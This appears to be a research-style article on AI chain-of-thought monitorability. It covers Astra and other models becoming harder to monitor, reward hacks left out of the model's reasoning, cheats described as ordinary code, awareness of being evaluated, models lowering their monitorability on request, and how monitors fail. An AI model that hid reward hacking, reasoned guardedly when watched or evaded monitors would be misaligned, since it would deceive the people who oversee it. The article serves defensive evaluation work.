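Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. In March, OpenAI reported that larger models had more control but that additional training after pretraining reduced it. Astra's control increased over the course of reinforcement learning, the opposite of what a developer relying on the earlier pattern would have expected. Even a well-supported trend may not hold for a new model, so each new model needs to be tested.

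OpenAI is still investigating why Astra differs. It is fairly confident that no grader put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, and quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the increase in control. The increase correlates with greater silent ability. OpenAI's forecast that models will become harder to monitor is based on these two measures, though it calls them imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

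Direct pressure can add to the problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an analysis from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon of a small training run with pressure on the model's thoughts. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. A company that repeats such measurements during training can stop early or, as Korbak and colleagues suggest, go back to an earlier version of the model.

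### How Astra's reasoning became less informative

OpenAI used Guan and colleagues' tests to measure how much worse monitors perform with Astra. It compared three kinds of monitor: one that read only the chain of thought, one that read only actions and outputs, and one that read everything.

Averaged across the tests, Astra was harder than Sol to monitor through its chain of thought for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and its short reasoning often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests, including one with impossible coding tasks.

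The gap remained in two tests, one about destructive actions and one about whether a patient's opinion had swayed medical advice. Even when Astra wrote at length in these tests, it gave reasons that seemed independent of the influence OpenAI had planted.

When Astra cheated on impossible coding tasks, it often described the workaround as an ordinary way of organising code, while Sol more often said that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor that scores stated reasons has the same difficulty with a bland description whether or not it is deliberate.

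The monitor that read only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. In one test, Astra leaked the same confidential figures as Sol but hid them less skilfully. In another, the monitor did worse with Sol because it wrongly flagged some of Sol's acceptable work. The monitor that read everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because its alignment tests suggest that the model is more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. The company warns that similar declines in future models would soon leave it with much less confidence in its current monitoring. It says it will not accept further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but has not specified the limit.

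### How a fixed test set can mislead

The same test can measure different things as models improve, even if a developer reuses it to keep results comparable. Suppose the test uses sabotage tasks that take a person about 20 minutes to plan. A model that can silently solve only 6-minute problems has to write out much of the plan, so a monitor with a true-positive rate of 90% is detecting reasoning the model needs to write. The monitor may also reach 90% on a model that can silently solve 40-minute problems, but only because that model still has the habit of thinking aloud. The second result is much less likely to last under optimization pressure.

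The minutes come from mathematics problems and don't convert exactly to sabotage tasks. A developer can check directly whether the model needs reasoning for the sabotage tasks by running them with reasoning switched off, where the provider allows it. If the model still completes them, they no longer require reasoning, and the developer should add harder ones.

Old problems can also end up in a new model's training data. The Institute cautioned that this may have inflated Astra's early result of 30.9 minutes. The developer can avoid this by using newly written problems and keeping them private.

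A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. 凤凰网 reports that in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, and found that it discussed whether it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

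Some models can also change their measured monitorability on request. OpenAI asked Astra to be more or less monitorable in a test with reward hacking. The monitor caught fewer hacks when Astra was trying to be less monitorable, while Sol's results barely changed. Astra did not manage to become more monitorable than usual, which is somewhat reassuring. But a model could still make a monitor look better than it is by reasoning openly in tests and guardedly in real work. Other developers could make their tests more realistic by starting from partial records of employees' real coding sessions, as OpenAI does in one of its sabotage tests.

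A test set can miss a change because nobody has written the relevant test yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its chain of thought, but nobody knew this when the model came out because CoT-Control did not exist yet.

The AI Security Institute found in November 2026 that a monitor's measured miss rate depended heavily on how well prepared the tested agent was. A developer should therefore run the known cheats under at least three prompts: one that doesn't mention monitoring, one that says a monitor is reading, and one that asks the agent to avoid detection. With Astra, the difference in results between these prompts was often more informative than any single result.

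The comparison also depends on the number of cheats tested. If a monitor catches 90% of 20 known cheats by the old model and 70% of 20 by the new one, the standard error of the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the 20-point drop could be due to chance. With 100 cheats per model, the standard error is about 5.5 points, and the same drop would be hard to attribute to chance.

Reading the records behind any large change is also worthwhile. OpenAI did this and found that some apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader about which actions required the user's consent. Scoring errors like these can make a new model look better or worse than it is.

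### When to rely less on reasons

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of a new agent's known cheats under an ordinary prompt and 50% once the prompt mentions monitoring. The developer should plan on 50% or less, because the agent may learn or guess that a monitor is reading its reasoning. If the detection rate falls nearly to the false-positive rate when the agent tries to avoid detection, the monitor's score wouldn't survive serious optimization pressure, even if it works well today.

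The developer should also repeat the comparison of the monitor's results with and without the reasons. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the share of GPT-5's hidden side tasks that monitors caught rose by more than 50 percentage points when they could read its reasoning. The increase was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, and the monitors already caught Claude very often without them. The more a monitor's true-positive rate depends on the reasons, the further it could fall if a new model's reasons are less informative.

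Shorter or missing reasons are another warning sign. The Institute found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing in some long simulated cyberattacks. A monitor should not count a missing summary as clean, because its pass rate would then rise as more summaries went missing.

Once a model can carry out a harmful act without writing out its reasoning, the developer should let its stated reasons raise suspicion of that act but not lower it. If the act would do serious damage, the developer can also restrict the agent's permissions or keep using an older model that is easier to monitor.

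Monitors can rely on an agent's recorded actions for much of their evidence. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage simulated company systems, a monitor designed for that environment and shown the full record caught nearly all the successful attempts. But monitors often can't infer intent from actions, and METR found that when a monitor can't see an agent's reasoning, the agent's chance of evading it seems to depend on how capable the agent is relative to the monitor.

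Recorded effects are better evidence when a program can check them, for example by running the repaired date function on dates the agent has never seen. These checks find only the kinds of damage that someone thought to look for. They also can't distinguish an agent that fails on purpose from one that can't do the task, which matters when a developer uses an agent's test results to decide how dangerous it is.

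Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, may reveal influences that it doesn't write down. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads these numbers, to detect whether a model had relied on a planted hint. On mathematics, monitors that read written reasoning could match the probe, but models that reason in internal numbers produce no such text. Monitors trained on translations of that internal reasoning into words matched the probe on mathematics but not on general questions. Probes require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have. OpenAI is still investigating probes as an alternative to reading the chain of thought.
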